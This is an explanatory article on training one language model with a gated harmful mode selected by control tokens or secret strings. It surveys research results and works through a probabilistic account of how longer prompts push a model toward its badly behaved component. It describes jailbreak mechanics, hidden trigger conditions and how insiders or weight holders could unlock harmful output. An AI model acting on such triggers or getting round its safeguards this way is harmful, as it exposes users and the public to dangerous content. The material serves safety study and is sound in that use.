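# Safety risks of a single model that contains a dialable unsafe mode

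## How training puts a safe and an unsafe mode in one model

Conditional training teaches one language model several ways of responding. Trainers attach a label to each example response, and the model learns which kind of response goes with which label. Whoever runs the model can then choose a kind of response by supplying its label. The labels may stand for harmless differences, such as a formal and a casual tone, or for degrees of safety. Some developers have built models in which one label brings out harmful answers that the model avoids under the others. People disagree about whether anyone should build and deploy such a model. Some think a harmful behavior is safer when it is tied to a label than when it might appear anywhere. Others think a deployed model should not contain the behavior at all. A third view is that what matters most is who can reach the behavior, through the label or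 any other route.

A language model estimates the probability of sequences of tokens (Korbak, 2024, *Aligning language models with human preferences*). A token is a word, a piece of a word or a single character from a fixed vocabulary, to which developers can add special items. Given the start of a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and it writes by drawing one token at a time from those probabilities. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers. Developers first set the weights by pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a huge body of text, much of it from the internet. Fine-tuning then adjusts the weights on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions with good answers. Refusal training is fine-tuning on examples of harmful requests and replies that decline them.

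In a chat product, the provider's software, called the serving stack, usually puts a block of instructions called the system prompt before the user's message. Users usually don't see this prompt. The serving stack joins the system prompt and the message into one sequence of tokens, and the model continues that sequence.

### The procedure

We call the label a condition, written c. A condition can be a plain-language instruction, an attribute value, or a control token. SteerLM, a 2023 method, uses attributes that users can set. A control token is a special vocabulary item or fixed string that the trainers reserve for use as a condition. A mode is the pattern of responses the model gives under one condition. In an unsafe mode, the model gives harmful responses because its trainers taught it to.

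Suppose the request x is "How can I read my partner's messages without her noticing?" The trainers write three responses to it and give each a condition.

| Condition | Response in the training data |
|---|---|
| A (safe) | Explains that reading someone's messages in secret is often illegal, and suggests ways to raise the worry with her openly |
| B (harmful) | Names a type of spying app and gives the steps for hiding it on her phone |
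| C (refusing) | Declines in one sentence |

Each row becomes a training example: a request x, a condition c and a response y. The model reads x and c, and the training program looks up the probability that the model gives to y. The quantity that training drives down, the loss, is

L = −Σ log p(y | x, c)

with the sum running over all the examples. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it, so the logarithm turns the product into a sum over tokens. A response to which the model gives probability 1 adds nothing to the loss. One with probability 1/2 adds 0.69, and one with probability 1/100 adds 4.6. The program works out how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, shifts the weights in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times over. Si, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Switchable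 Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training*, use this loss for a model with a constructive, a harmful and a refusing mode, and they stress that it is the loss of ordinary fine-tuning. The construction of the data does the work.

It is worth seeing why the model comes to depend on the condition, since nobody programs it to. Take the condition out of the table. The same request now appears equally often with three different responses, and the best that any setting of the weights can achieve is to give each a probability of one third. The loss then sticks at log 3, about 1.10 per example, however long training goes on. Put the condition back and the model can give each response a probability near 1 under its own condition, so the loss can fall towards zero. Only a model whose output varies with c can collect that saving of 1.10. (In general the saving equals the information that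 the condition carries about the response once the request is known. Real responses vary in wording, so the loss never gets to zero, but the gap has the same source.)

The formula has no term for harm, so giving the harmful response under B lowers the loss just as giving the safe response under A does. If the data contain both equally often, the model learns both equally well. The formula also covers only inputs that carry a condition. Unless the trainers include unlabelled examples too, the model's default behavior when the input has no condition depends on earlier training and on how the new training generalizes.

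When the model is used, someone has to supply the condition c. In a chat product, the serving stack can write it into the system prompt, where it is a few tokens among many.

### Where the labels came from

The method began as a way to control style. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues at Salesforce (2019) trained a model with 1.63 billion parameters on 140 gigabytes of text, with a "control code" at the front of each training sequence. They needed no human labellers because they based the codes on the text's source, such as Wikipedia, a collection of books, Amazon reviews or a particular Reddit forum. Their loss is the formula above without a separate request, −Σ log p(x | c), where x is the whole text. Given the words "A knife", the model continued with a scream and a spider under the code for horror, and with a satisfied customer and a rating of 4.0 under the code for reviews.

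Researchers soon used the same technique against offensive text. In *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), they further pretrained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on documents marked with either a toxic or a nontoxic token, then put the nontoxic token in front of their prompts. In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023), Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues at NVIDIA tested two kinds of label, a raw toxicity score and a written instruction stating whether the sample is toxic. The written instruction worked better and cut the probability of toxic output by up to 61%.

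In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) applied the labels to single sentences or lines of code. An automatic scorer rated each one, and it received a "good" tag if its score reached a threshold and a "bad" tag otherwise. The resulting models produced up to ten times less undesirable text than ordinarily pretrained ones. Because the training loss covers the tags as well as the text, the model also learns to predict the tags, so it could write a bad tag in the middle of its own output and continue with undesirable text. To prevent this, the researchers began each generated text with the good tag and set the probability of the bad tag to zero. They also left 1% of the training sentences untagged, which slightly improved general ability. They conjecture that untagged text would otherwise be unfamiliar to the model.

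Google's PaLM 2 report (2023) applied the idea to a large commercial model. Korbak and colleagues cite it as getting good results on toxicity by adding control tokens to only a fraction of the pretraining data. According to *Down the Toxicity Rabbit Hole* (2023), the report mentions training with scores from Perspective API, which rates how toxic a text is.

These researchers wanted the model to produce good text when given the good tag, and they used the bad tag to label the rest of the training data. They did not intend to build an unsafe mode, but the model learned from the same loss what belongs under each tag, so changing the tag is enough to request unsafe text.

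A string can work as a condition to a degree even if no one trained it as one. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) labels training text by its source. The resulting model produced less toxic text when prompted with Wikipedia's web address. A standard model without this training also did so, but the effect was weaker.

### Three designs that look alike from outside

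An operator who changes a setting and sees the model stop refusing requests cannot tell from that alone which of three things the developers built. The risks differ considerably among the three.

In one design, developers train the model to give harmful responses under a specific condition, as in row B above. *Beyond Static Alignment* (2026) describes switching between safety modes inside a single model as a growing line of work, though some of this work isn't aimed at modes for customer use. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) places a token before hazardous sentences so that the model learns them but keeps them out of its default behavior. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a quarantine mode that is switched on by a marker in the system prompt. Misaligned material appears in training only under that marker, in the hope that the tendency to misbehave stays tied to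 it. In all of these cases, removing the condition from the serving stack leaves the weights unchanged, so they still encode whatever the harmful examples taught.

In another design, only refusal depends on a tag. For *Refusal Tokens* (2024), Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3 8B on responses that begin with one of two tags, one for refusals and one for ordinary answers. The model generates the tag itself before any other text, and the provider can let the refusal tag through only if its probability exceeds a chosen threshold T. The provider can therefore reduce refusals by raising T, or increase them by lowering it, without retraining. In one example, the model is asked when George Orwell wrote *The Invisible Man*. It corrects the mistake and names H. G. Wells when T is low, but answers "1952" when T is high.

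The tag strongly influences the response but does not determine it. In one test by Jain and colleagues, the model answered in 29 of the 1,048 responses that began with the refusal tag, often after a disclaimer, and refused in 46 of the 323 that began with the other tag. Suppressing the refusal tag does not restore the original model, because fine-tuning has changed the weights. It produces a model that refuses less, and the fine-tuning with these tags included no deliberately harmful answers.

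*MOSAIC* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) freezes a safety-trained model and learns a few vectors for each category of request, which the serving stack places in front of the input like extra tokens. Because the weights never change, removing the vectors restores the original model exactly. For requests in an active category, training minimizes −Σ log p(refusal | vectors, request). This loss has the same form as the one in conditional training, but here training adjusts the condition rather than the model. For other requests, a second term penalizes any difference between the model's output probabilities with and without the vectors, to prevent unwanted refusals. With five vectors per category (about 20,500 numbers, compared with 8 billion in Llama-3.1-8B), the model refused at least 99.8% of the requests it was supposed to refuse and between 1.8% and 4.3% of those it was not.

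Removing the vectors restores the frozen model exactly, so the safety of removing them depends on which model was frozen. Peng and colleagues chose categories such as alcohol, betting and horror, which mainstream models already discuss with adults, so the permissive state in their experiment is an ordinary chat assistant. If they had frozen a model with no refusal training, removing the vectors would have exposed whatever content that model would produce.

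The remaining design leaves the model unchanged and adjusts an external safeguard, a separate classifier or rule that blocks inputs or outputs. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), for example, describes a guard model that reads another model's response token by token. In its training data, every token before the point where a response turns harmful is labeled safe, and every token after it is labeled unsafe. Training gives tokens within 16 places of that point three to five times the usual weight, because they determine when the guard fires. A provider can relax a guard like this for a single account, such as a vetted laboratory's. Doing so doesn't change the main model's input or weights, so it creates no unsafe mode, but it lets through harmful output that the model already produces.

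### Knowledge, tendency, mode and condition

"The model can do harm" can mean at least four things, and people discussing these designs often mistakenly treat them as one property. The model's weights may encode harmful knowledge, such as how spying apps hide on a phone. The model may tend to use that knowledge when someone asks. It may have a mode in which training has made such answers the expected response. And there may be a condition that selects that mode.

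In practice, the knowledge, tendency, mode and condition can vary separately. A newly pretrained model can have the knowledge without a mode or a condition. Refusal training reduces the tendency but may leave the knowledge unchanged. MOSAIC has conditions but no harmful mode for them to select. A provider can retire a condition by removing a string from its software and still ship the mode. A developer can also add a mode without adding much knowledge. Si and colleagues had the base model write the harmful training responses, so it largely had the knowledge in them already. Intervening on one of the four may have little effect on the others, and evidence that a condition is hard to guess doesn't show how strong the tendency is.

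### Who can write what

The risk also depends on who is trying to reach the harmful behavior. The four relevant actors differ in which parts of the system they can write or change.

An ordinary user writes messages and may upload files, which the serving stack places in the user's part of the input. The user can phrase requests in any way and try as often as the provider allows, but cannot edit the system prompt, the sampling settings or the weights. A business that builds a product on the model writes the system prompt, or the part of it that the provider opens to customers. The business can therefore put text where conditions normally go, and that text reaches the model in every conversation its customers have. It cannot control what the provider adds around that text, or the safeguards that the provider reserves for itself.

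An insider at the provider can change the serving stack. Depending on their job, they may be able to choose the condition, unblock a tag, move a refusal threshold or switch off an external safeguard, for one account or for all. Many insiders can do this without handling the weights.

Someone who has the weights needs none of these permissions, whether they lawfully downloaded an open-weights model or stole the weights. They can write the entire input, including any condition, decide which tokens the model may produce, run it without the provider's external safeguards, and fine-tune it again on data of their choosing.

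## The case for conditioning: teach the harmful response and gate it

Developers who deliberately build a harmful mode mostly intend it for a closed service, where the provider keeps the weights and outsiders see only the model's output. Their main argument in that setting is that gating the harmful response is more precise than refusal training or unlearning. Dangerous knowledge shares vocabulary and concepts with ordinary expertise, so facts that help someone develop a vaccine can also help someone make a virus more dangerous. A model trained only to refuse dangerous questions has to learn some feature that distinguishes them from other questions, and the easiest one to learn is their wording. It then refuses medical students as well as attackers. Unlearning has a similar problem, because edits that damage dangerous knowledge tend to damage related knowledge too.

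*Mark, Don't Erase*, by researchers at the Korean company NAVER, calls this approach "conditioning, not suppression". If the training data contain both a refusal and the real answer to the same question, with a condition to tell them apart, the model has to represent the answer to fit the data. It can then base the refusal on the answer instead of on the wording of the question. On this view, a model that represents exactly what it must withhold will also recognize when a question doesn't call for that content. Ordinary users get the refusal because the provider never supplies them with the condition that unlocks the answer.

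A company may want a permissive model for testing its defenses, a helpful one for the public and a strict one for risky requests, but Si and colleagues object to the expense of maintaining them separately. Because fine-tuning may leave harmful knowledge in place, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) suggest in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that developers strengthen a model's knowledge of toxic language from the start, to help it recognize such language in its own output.

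Learning the harmful response may well make a refusal more precise, but these arguments conflate that claim with the claim that the deployed model should keep a condition that elicits the response. An experiment can support the first claim without supporting the second.

### An early result with good and bad tags

Korbak and colleagues trained small models of 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens, with three separate goals: text without offensive language, text without personal information such as phone numbers, and Python code that follows the standard style guide. For each goal, they compared conditional training, which uses good and bad tags, with ordinary pretraining and four other methods that use the same automatic scores. One of these methods, filtering, removes the documents with the worst average scores and repeats the rest several times to fill the token budget. Another,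 unlikelihood training, keeps the bad passages but trains the model to assign them lower probability.

Conditional training did well. On offensive language, a classifier put the average probability that the model's text was toxic at 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining. The researchers then attacked each model for ten rounds with prompts written by OpenAI's InstructGPT. In each round, InstructGPT saw four prompts from a pool and wrote 20 similar ones. The target model answered each prompt 512 times, and the prompt's value, u, was the average badness of those answers. The chance that a prompt would serve as an example in the next round was proportional to exp(u/β), so a small β concentrated the search on the most successful prompts. The researchers ran this ten-round procedure ten times for each model and goal.

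After ten rounds of attack, conditional training and filtering were the most robust methods overall. Unlikelihood training was the best by a wide margin on offensive language but the worst on personal information. The most effective prompt against the ordinary model, a line of abuse, drew answers with an average toxicity of 0.96, compared with 0.16 for the most effective prompt against the conditional model. A model trained with the tags from the start leaked as much personal information after ten rounds as a model given the tags only in fine-tuning leaked after one. No method made a model safe, and the scores were still rising in the tenth round.

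Filtering weakens the case for conditioning because it did about as well under attack without showing the model the worst documents at all. Conditional training did better at preserving general ability. The researchers estimated this partly by comparing each model's output probabilities with those of GPT-3, a much larger model, and for two of the three goals filtering reduced general ability more than any other method. The difference shrank once they fine-tuned the models on eight language-understanding tasks. In the offensive-language experiment, the conditional model then averaged 71.4, the filtered one 71.0 and the ordinary one 72.1, with standard deviations of half a point or more.

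Korbak and colleagues report no test of any model under the bad tag. Even during the ten rounds of attacks, they kept the good tag in place and blocked the bad one, so the results measure how hard it is to get bad text out of the good mode by prompting. They don't measure how bad the text under the bad tag would have been, or how well the tag would have worked as a gate.

### One model with three modes

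Si and colleagues wanted to make all the modes usable. They had Qwen3-8B, an open-weights model from the Chinese company Alibaba, write its own training data. In a single prompt, they asked it for three answers to each request: a lawful and constructive one (positive), one that ignored all safety rules (negative), and a polite refusal. The prompt also listed risks, drawn from a taxonomy of 14 categories with detailed guidance for English and from a national standard on generative AI for Chinese. This produced three answers to each of 10,977 English requests, and 16,521 answers of each kind in Chinese.

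The researchers mixed these with ordinary conversations and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B in a single stage. They conditioned each mode on its own secret string of eight random characters in the system prompt. They intended the positive mode for the public and the negative mode for in-house red-teaming, which means generating attacks and harmful text to test defenses. The refusing mode would turn on when a separate moderation system flagged a request.

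A classifier then sorted the English model's responses on five test sets. The averages were:

| Mode that the condition selects | Constructive | Harmful | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 95.8% | 0.6% | 3.6% |
| Negative | 31.8% | 67.8% | 0.4% |
| Refusing | 11.4% | 0.0% | 88.6% |

In the positive mode, almost all the harmful responses came from a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. The model responded harmfully to 3% of them. The negative mode looks less reliable at producing harmful responses than it is, because some of the test requests were harmless and left it nothing harmful to say. One test set contains 250 safe requests and 200 unsafe ones, and the negative mode responded harmfully to 71% of the unsafe ones.

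The strings work as a switch, but it is harder to tell whether training the negative mode made the positive mode safer. Comparisons with other versions of the model help. Si and colleagues give a safe, constructive response 2 points, a refusal 1 and a harmful response 0, then rescale the average to a 0–100 range. Qwen3-8B started at 78.3 in English. It scored 77.6 after fine-tuning on positive answers it had generated by themselves. When it generated each positive answer alongside a negative answer and a refusal, fine-tuning on only the positive answers raised the score to 93.0. Adding the negative answers and refusals to the training set raised it to 97.6.

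About 15 of the 20 points of improvement therefore came from how the model wrote the positive answers. It apparently wrote better ones when it had to contrast them with something worse. Training on the harmful answers accounts for at most the last 4.5 points. A version with no condition that calls up harmful answers also scored 97.6. It went through ordinary fine-tuning and then direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. But in Chinese, the three-mode model scored higher, 95.0 against 92.8.

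### The safety alignment margin

Si and colleagues also propose a measure of how far apart the modes are. For each response i, they record the score that the model gives to every possible first token, and they group the responses by the label that the classifier assigns to the finished text. Let a(i) be the average distance between response i's scores and those of the other responses in its group, and b(i) the average distance to the responses in the nearest other group. The distance is one minus the cosine similarity. The margin is the average of s(i) over all n responses:

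margin = (1/n) Σ s(i), where s(i) = (b(i) − a(i)) / max{a(i), b(i)}

A value near 1 means that the groups are tight and far apart, a value near 0 means that they overlap, and a negative value means that responses tend to be closer to another group than to their own. The three-mode model had a margin of 0.131 on the English jailbreaks, compared with 0.033 for Qwen3-8B and −0.013 for the DPO version. Even 0.131 is a modest separation, since a response with s(i) = 0.131 is 87% as far from its own group as from the nearest other one.

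Si and colleagues seem too generous in treating the margin as evidence of robustness. They computed it from 1,000 responses in each mode for the three-mode model, but from 1,000 responses in a single mode for each of the others. They acknowledge that a margin between behaviors doesn't naturally apply to a model with only one, and that a low margin doesn't imply poor safety. Indeed, the DPO version had a negative margin and a safety score just as high. The margin does support the claim that the strings influence a response from its first token.

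### A second set of judges

The labels behind all of these figures come from Si and colleagues' own classifier. They reviewed 2,540 responses by hand and found it 97.5% accurate. In an extended version of their paper, they added three openly available safety classifiers, which decide by majority vote, and two language models that grade how helpful a response is. They used these to evaluate a bilingual version of the three-mode model, in its positive mode, on six sets of test requests.

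The committee confirmed the gain in safety, rating 97.4% of the model's responses safe, against 70.8% for Qwen3-8B. But the model's helpfulness grade averaged only 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.50 for Qwen3-8B and 0.20 for gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, its helpfulness grade was 0.03, although it had scored 96 out of 100 with the in-house classifier. Refusals earn half marks from that classifier, so a score of 96 requires most responses to be constructive.

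The two results are compatible because the graders were told to ignore ethics and judge only whether a response answers the question, and a reply that steers someone away from building a weapon doesn't. Still, the graders' ratings suggest that many "constructive" replies to harmful requests give the person asking little more than a refusal would. The committee did not rate the negative and refusing modes, so the figures for switching between modes still depend on the in-house classifier.

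### Token Inoculation

The best test of the precision argument is Token Inoculation, the method in *Mark, Don't Erase*. Its training data come from WMDP, a benchmark of knowledge that could help someone make weapons. WMDP-Bio, the biology part, consists of a multiple-choice exam and a collection of scientific documents.

The researchers first decide which sentences in those documents are hazardous. They take 1,000 sentences with words for laboratory manipulation, such as "plasmid" or "CRISPR", and 1,000 with clinical words, such as "patient" or "mortality". They use a standard program to turn each sentence into a vector, and define a hazard axis as the direction from the average clinical vector to the average manipulation vector. A sentence's hazard score is the cosine similarity between its vector and this axis. The 40.5% of sentences that score above 0.15 get the control token.

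Training then has two stages. In the first, an existing chat model continues its pretraining on 5,000 of the marked documents and 10,000 general ones from Wikipedia. The loss skips the token itself, so the model learns what follows the token without learning to write it. In the second stage, the model is fine-tuned on 2,000 hazardous multiple-choice questions, each with the token followed by the answer. The fine-tuning data also includes 500 of the same questions without the token, each followed by a refusal, and 7,089 ordinary examples that help the model keep its other abilities. In deployment, the serving stack leaves the token out, and the model refuses hazardous questions. The method adapts inoculation prompting, in which trainers explicitly ask for an unwanted behavior during training so that the model won't show it when it isn't asked to.

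For comparison, the researchers trained a version with the same refusals and ordinary examples but without the 2,000 answers. They also tried several unlearning methods, and RMU did best. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-14B, in percent. The MMLU column combines biology, virology and non-science subjects from a widely used general exam. In the open-ended columns, the model wrote its own answers instead of choosing from a list.

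| | WMDP-Bio correct | MMLU correct | Open-ended: hazardous questions refused | Open-ended: hazardous replies with usable detail | Open-ended: virology correct | Open-ended: virology refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 79.2 | 79.7 | 0.5 | 45.0 | 34.3 | 0.0 |
| Token Inoculation | 17.9 | 74.2 | 87.9 | 6.9 | 29.5 | 30.1 |
| Refusal training only | 1.9 | 47.9 | 94.7 | 3.5 | 21.7 | 48.2 |
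| Unlearning (RMU) | 22.9 | 72.7 | 0.4 | 13.8 | 24.7 | 0.0 |

Token Inoculation scores below the 25% expected from guessing among four options because a refusal counts as a wrong answer. Refusal training alone suppressed the hazardous answers almost completely, but it lowered the MMLU score by 32 points. When training also included the hazardous answers, gated by the token, the score fell by less than 6 points.

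The researchers combine safety and usefulness into one score. Safety is the fraction of the original model's accuracy on hazardous questions that is lost, 1 − 17.9/79.2 = 0.77. Usefulness is the fraction of its virology accuracy that remains, 48.2/53.6 = 0.90. Token Inoculation's score is their harmonic mean, 0.83, which would be low if either were low. RMU scores 0.69 and refusal training 0.42. The refusal training score is uncertain because it averages three runs with a standard deviation of 0.35, and refusal training scored 0.64 in another experiment on the same model. Token Inoculation also had the highest score on the other four models the researchers tried, but on Microsoft's Phi-4 it led refusal training by only 0.79 to 0.76, well within the variation between runs. On the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, Token Inoculation lowered MMLU from 63.9 to 49.8, a larger drop than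 RMU caused.

On open-ended questions, RMU almost never makes the model refuse. The model answers wrongly instead, and a wrong answer can still contain real procedures or quantities, which multiple choice can't show. Three language models judged each reply, and it counted as a leak if any one of them found such usable detail. On the 142 questions whose correct answers are themselves the most usable, 38.7% of RMU's replies leaked, against 8.5% for Token Inoculation and 2.8% for plain refusal training, so someone who cares only about leaks would choose refusal training. Each of these figures comes from a single run, and the researchers retrained the two refusing models for the open-ended format but not the unlearned ones.

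The inoculated model was more precise only in relative terms, and it still refused nearly a third of the ordinary virology questions. Ordinary and hazardous questions are hard to separate. In a map of the model's internal activations just before it answered, 43% of the virology questions lay inside the region that holds 90% of the hazardous ones. On the multiple-choice version, the model refused 97 of 166 virology questions after refusal training, compared with 33 after Token Inoculation.

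Both training stages seem to matter. Without the marks in the documents, the fine-tuned model still answered 36.9% of WMDP-Bio correctly, about twice its score with them. But the marks are crude. In one passage about the Epstein–Barr virus, the token precedes a textbook fact about the immune cells that keep the infection in check. WMDP's creators also removed the most sensitive information before releasing the benchmark. The experiment therefore tests a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and the boundary around the real thing might be easier or harder to learn.

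### Does knowing more make the refusal more selective?

A better result for Token Inoculation could have many causes, so the researchers ran a randomized test. They started from one model that had finished continued pretraining and varied the share of the 2,000 answers under the token that were correct, using five levels from 30% to 100%. The refusals, ordinary examples and training settings stayed the same. They trained 25 models, five at each level, and excluded one because its refusal rates fell outside preset limits, which left 24.

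For each model they computed the selectivity of its refusals:

selectivity = 1 − (refusal rate on benign questions) / (refusal rate on hazardous questions)

Selectivity is 1 if the model refuses only hazardous questions and 0 if it refuses both kinds equally often. In the open-ended results above, with virology as the benign subject, selectivity was 0.66 for Token Inoculation and 0.49 for refusal training alone. Across the 24 models, selectivity rose with the number of hazardous questions the model could answer correctly when given the token. The rank correlation was 0.54, where 1 means the two orderings match exactly. If there were no real relationship, a correlation this strong would occur less than 1% of the time.

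This is the most direct support for the claim that a model refuses more precisely if it knows the answers, but it is weaker than a randomized design suggests. The researchers randomly assigned the share of correct answers in training, but the correlation uses the accuracy each model reached. Two models with the same training data can differ in accuracy for reasons that also affect their refusals. In a version of the test with longer written answers and 15 models, the effect remains but is somewhat smaller when measured against the assigned share, with a correlation of 0.52 compared with 0.68 for the accuracy reached.

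The test also can't separate the benefit of having the knowledge from the benefit of having a well-trained mode that expresses it. A model trained on wrong answers under the token 70% of the time lacks some knowledge, but it has also learned to associate the token with unreliable answers.

### Exposure to bad data without a harmful mode

If the benefit comes from knowledge, it should appear even when no condition calls up that knowledge. Two pretraining studies looked at something close to this.

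Li and colleagues began with the geometry of what a model learns. Models often represent a concept as a direction in the space of their internal activations. Since they have more concepts than dimensions, some directions must overlap, and changing one concept then disturbs others. The researchers define the entanglement of concept i as the largest overlap between its direction and any other:

E(i) = max |v(i) · v(j)| over all j ≠ i

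where each v is a vector of length 1. In a toy model with 12 concepts in 4 dimensions, the entanglement of a rare concept dropped as the training data included more examples of it. A model that has seen hardly any toxic text might therefore have a blurred representation of toxicity, which would be hard to suppress without side effects.

The experiments used models with about a billion parameters. Each model was trained on the same amount of clean web text plus a varying amount from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, up to 25% of the total. Adding 10% made the untreated model more toxic, raising its score from 41.4 to 49.5 out of 100, but it also made the toxicity easier to remove. One removal method finds the direction for toxicity in the model's activations and shifts them away from it while the model writes. With a weak shift, the model trained only on clean text scored 36.3 and the model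 with 10% from 4chan scored 16.3, and the two predicted ordinary text almost equally well. With DPO, the scores were 38.9 and 27.5, but with ordinary fine-tuning the 4chan data improved the score by under 2 points. Beyond 10%, the benefit of the shift began to shrink.

Evidence about deliberate attacks is thinner. Li and colleagues used an automated method that searches for harmful prompts with access to the model's internals. With a strong shift in place, the attack succeeded on 92 of 200 requests (46%) against the clean model and 77 of 200 (38.5%) against the other, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance.

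In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web text for harm from 0 to 5 and pretrained models of 1.7 billion parameters on different selections of it. They then gave every model the usual safety fine-tuning, followed by fine-tuning on school mathematics, which tends to weaken refusals. Harmful requests succeeded 38.8% of the time after pretraining on the raw data and 43.8% after pretraining only on text with a score of 0. The researchers suggest that a model with no experience of unsafe material can't learn how to respond to it. That may be right, but the restricted data also covered less of the world, and either explanation could account for this result alone.

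Material that discusses harm without reproducing it brought the rate down. Using a language model to rewrite moderately harmful pages so that they explained the risks cut the rate to 33.6%. Adding dialogues in which an assistant refuses requests based on the worst pages cut it to 25.1%, and then adding short educational texts on why such requests are wrong cut it to 20.0%. None of these steps required the models to learn a harmful reply as the right response to anything.

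Maini and colleagues also used a control token. They scattered it through the harmful text that remained in pretraining, so the model learned to predict it near such text. While the model writes, the software considers several possible continuations, discards the half after which the token is most likely to come next, and picks from the rest. The token is used to detect harmful text, and nobody supplies it to produce such text. With all the measures in place, attacks succeeded about 8% of the time, compared with about 30% for a model that had ordinary pretraining and met the token only in fine-tuning. The 8% appears to reflect the full recipe, including rewritten data, so introducing the token early may not explain the whole difference.

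### Does the harmful mode have to stay reachable?

These experiments don't show that it does. Li and colleagues did not use a gated mode, and Maini and colleagues used their token only to avoid harmful text. Korbak and colleagues blocked the bad tag whenever they used a model.

Si and colleagues' results point the same way. Their DPO version learned from harmful answers only as the worse response in each pair, and it was as safe in English as the three-mode model. They also built and released a variant with the negative mode disabled. On the committee's tests, 96.7% of its responses in the positive mode were safe, against 97.4% for the three-mode model. On a combined measure that multiplies each response's helpfulness by +1 if it is safe and −1 if it isn't, the variant scored slightly higher, 0.205 to 0.197. The variant also gained a new general-purpose mode, so the comparison doesn't isolate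 the effect of removing the negative one. But if the positive mode depended on having a harmful counterpart available, disabling the negative mode should have caused a clear drop in these scores, and it didn't.

Token Inoculation is the harder case, because the answers given under the token help make the refusals selective. When the serving stack supplies the token, the model still gets 80.4% of the WMDP-Bio questions right, about the same as before any of this training. After an extra round of refusal training on jailbreaks, both the open-ended inoculated model and the model with refusal training alone answered only about 1% of the hazardous questions correctly without the token. With the token, the inoculated model recovered to 43.6% on those questions and 40.4% on virology, while the refusal-only model stayed at 0.5% and 3.6%.

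That recovery is a real benefit of a reachable mode. It would let a provider serve a vetted virologist and the general public from the same weights, and it gives a red team a ready source of harmful text. But it benefits only people with access to the token and does not improve the refusals everyone else gets. To show that those refusals also depend on the mode staying reachable, someone would have to train a model to give the harmful answers under the token, then train it to refuse under the token as well, and check whether its default refusals become less selective. *Mark, Don't Erase* reports no such experiment. If the refusals stayed selective, developers could teach the harmful answers during training, then train the model to refuse under the token before release.

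## The case for exclusion: do not train a harmful mode into a deployed model

Someone can accept that harmful examples make a model's refusals more precise and still object to deploying the mode those examples teach. Training under a harmful condition gives the model knowledge, but also practice at answering dangerous requests in full, without hesitation or disclaimer, across thousands of examples. Afterwards, the input text is the only thing inside the model that keeps an ordinary user from getting such answers, and the user writes part of that text. If the refusals would stay just as selective without the mode, ordinary users bear this risk without any benefit.

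*Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs* (scasper, 2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues more broadly that an advanced model in a high-stakes setting should know only what its application requires. scasper contends that safety fine-tuning only thinly covers the abilities a model gained in pretraining, so jailbreaks or a little more fine-tuning can bring them back. Removing those abilities would also protect against failures that developers did not foresee and so could not test for. A removed ability, in scasper's proposal, should stay absent even under jailbreaks, after fine-tuning on a small dataset, and when the prompt contains relevant papers.

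A model with a gated harmful mode fails that standard by design. For instance, the inoculated model in *Mark, Don't Erase* recovers its hazardous knowledge as soon as it is given its token. But scasper doesn't discuss control tokens, and even cites Korbak and colleagues' work as a sign that alignment during pretraining can work better than fine-tuning. The case against conditional training is therefore an inference from scasper's principle.

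Some of the comments under the post favor conditioning. One commenter proposed it as an alternative to removal and thought Korbak and colleagues had shown "pretty conclusively" that it beats filtering. That overstates their results, since filtering held up about as well under attack. Another comment proposed "switchable scoping", or turning categories of behavior on and off for each query. A different commenter wanted models to stop being manipulative without losing the ability to notice manipulation. This comment suggests a more modest case for exclusion, in which developers remove the practised behavior but leave the model able to recognize it.

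### A model as a mixture of two components

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) express the worry about inputs mathematically in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They wrote about ordinary safety training, but their argument seems to fit a model with a built-in harmful mode even better.

They give every sentence a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for some behavior, such as politeness. A model's behavior is the average score of the sentences it produces. They then write the model's probability distribution over texts, P, as a mixture:

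P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the bad component before any prompt. This is like flipping a biased coin to assign the whole text to one of two writers, the bad one with probability α and the good one otherwise. Anyone predicting the next sentence has to judge from the text so far which of them is writing.

A prompt changes that judgment. The model gives a prompt s followed by a reply r the probability

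αP₋(s)P₋(r | s) + (1 − α)P₊(s)P₊(r | s)

Dividing by P(s) gives the probability of the reply once the prompt is in place. The result is again a mixture of the two components, with new weights. The ratio of the new weights is

odds after the prompt = [α / (1 − α)] × [P₋(s) / P₊(s)]

The first factor is the starting odds of the bad component. The second, the likelihood ratio, measures how much better the prompt fits the bad component than the good one. Each sentence contributes its own ratio, and the ratios multiply.

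Suppose the bad component starts at odds of 1 to 10,000, and each sentence of a prompt is three times as likely under the bad component as under the good one. After n sentences the odds are 3ⁿ to 10,000.

| Sentences in the prompt | Odds of the bad component | Its weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 10,000 | 0.01% |
| 4 | 81 to 10,000 | 0.8% |
| 6 | 729 to 10,000 | 6.8% |
| 8 | 6,561 to 10,000 | 39.6% |
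| 9 | 19,683 to 10,000 | 66.3% |
| 12 | 531,441 to 10,000 | 98.2% |

After the ninth sentence, the odds are better than even. A tester who stopped after four would have seen almost nothing wrong. If safety training made the attacker's starting odds 10,000 times worse, at 1 to 100 million, the attack would need only eight more sentences, for a total of 17.

### The theorem and its assumptions

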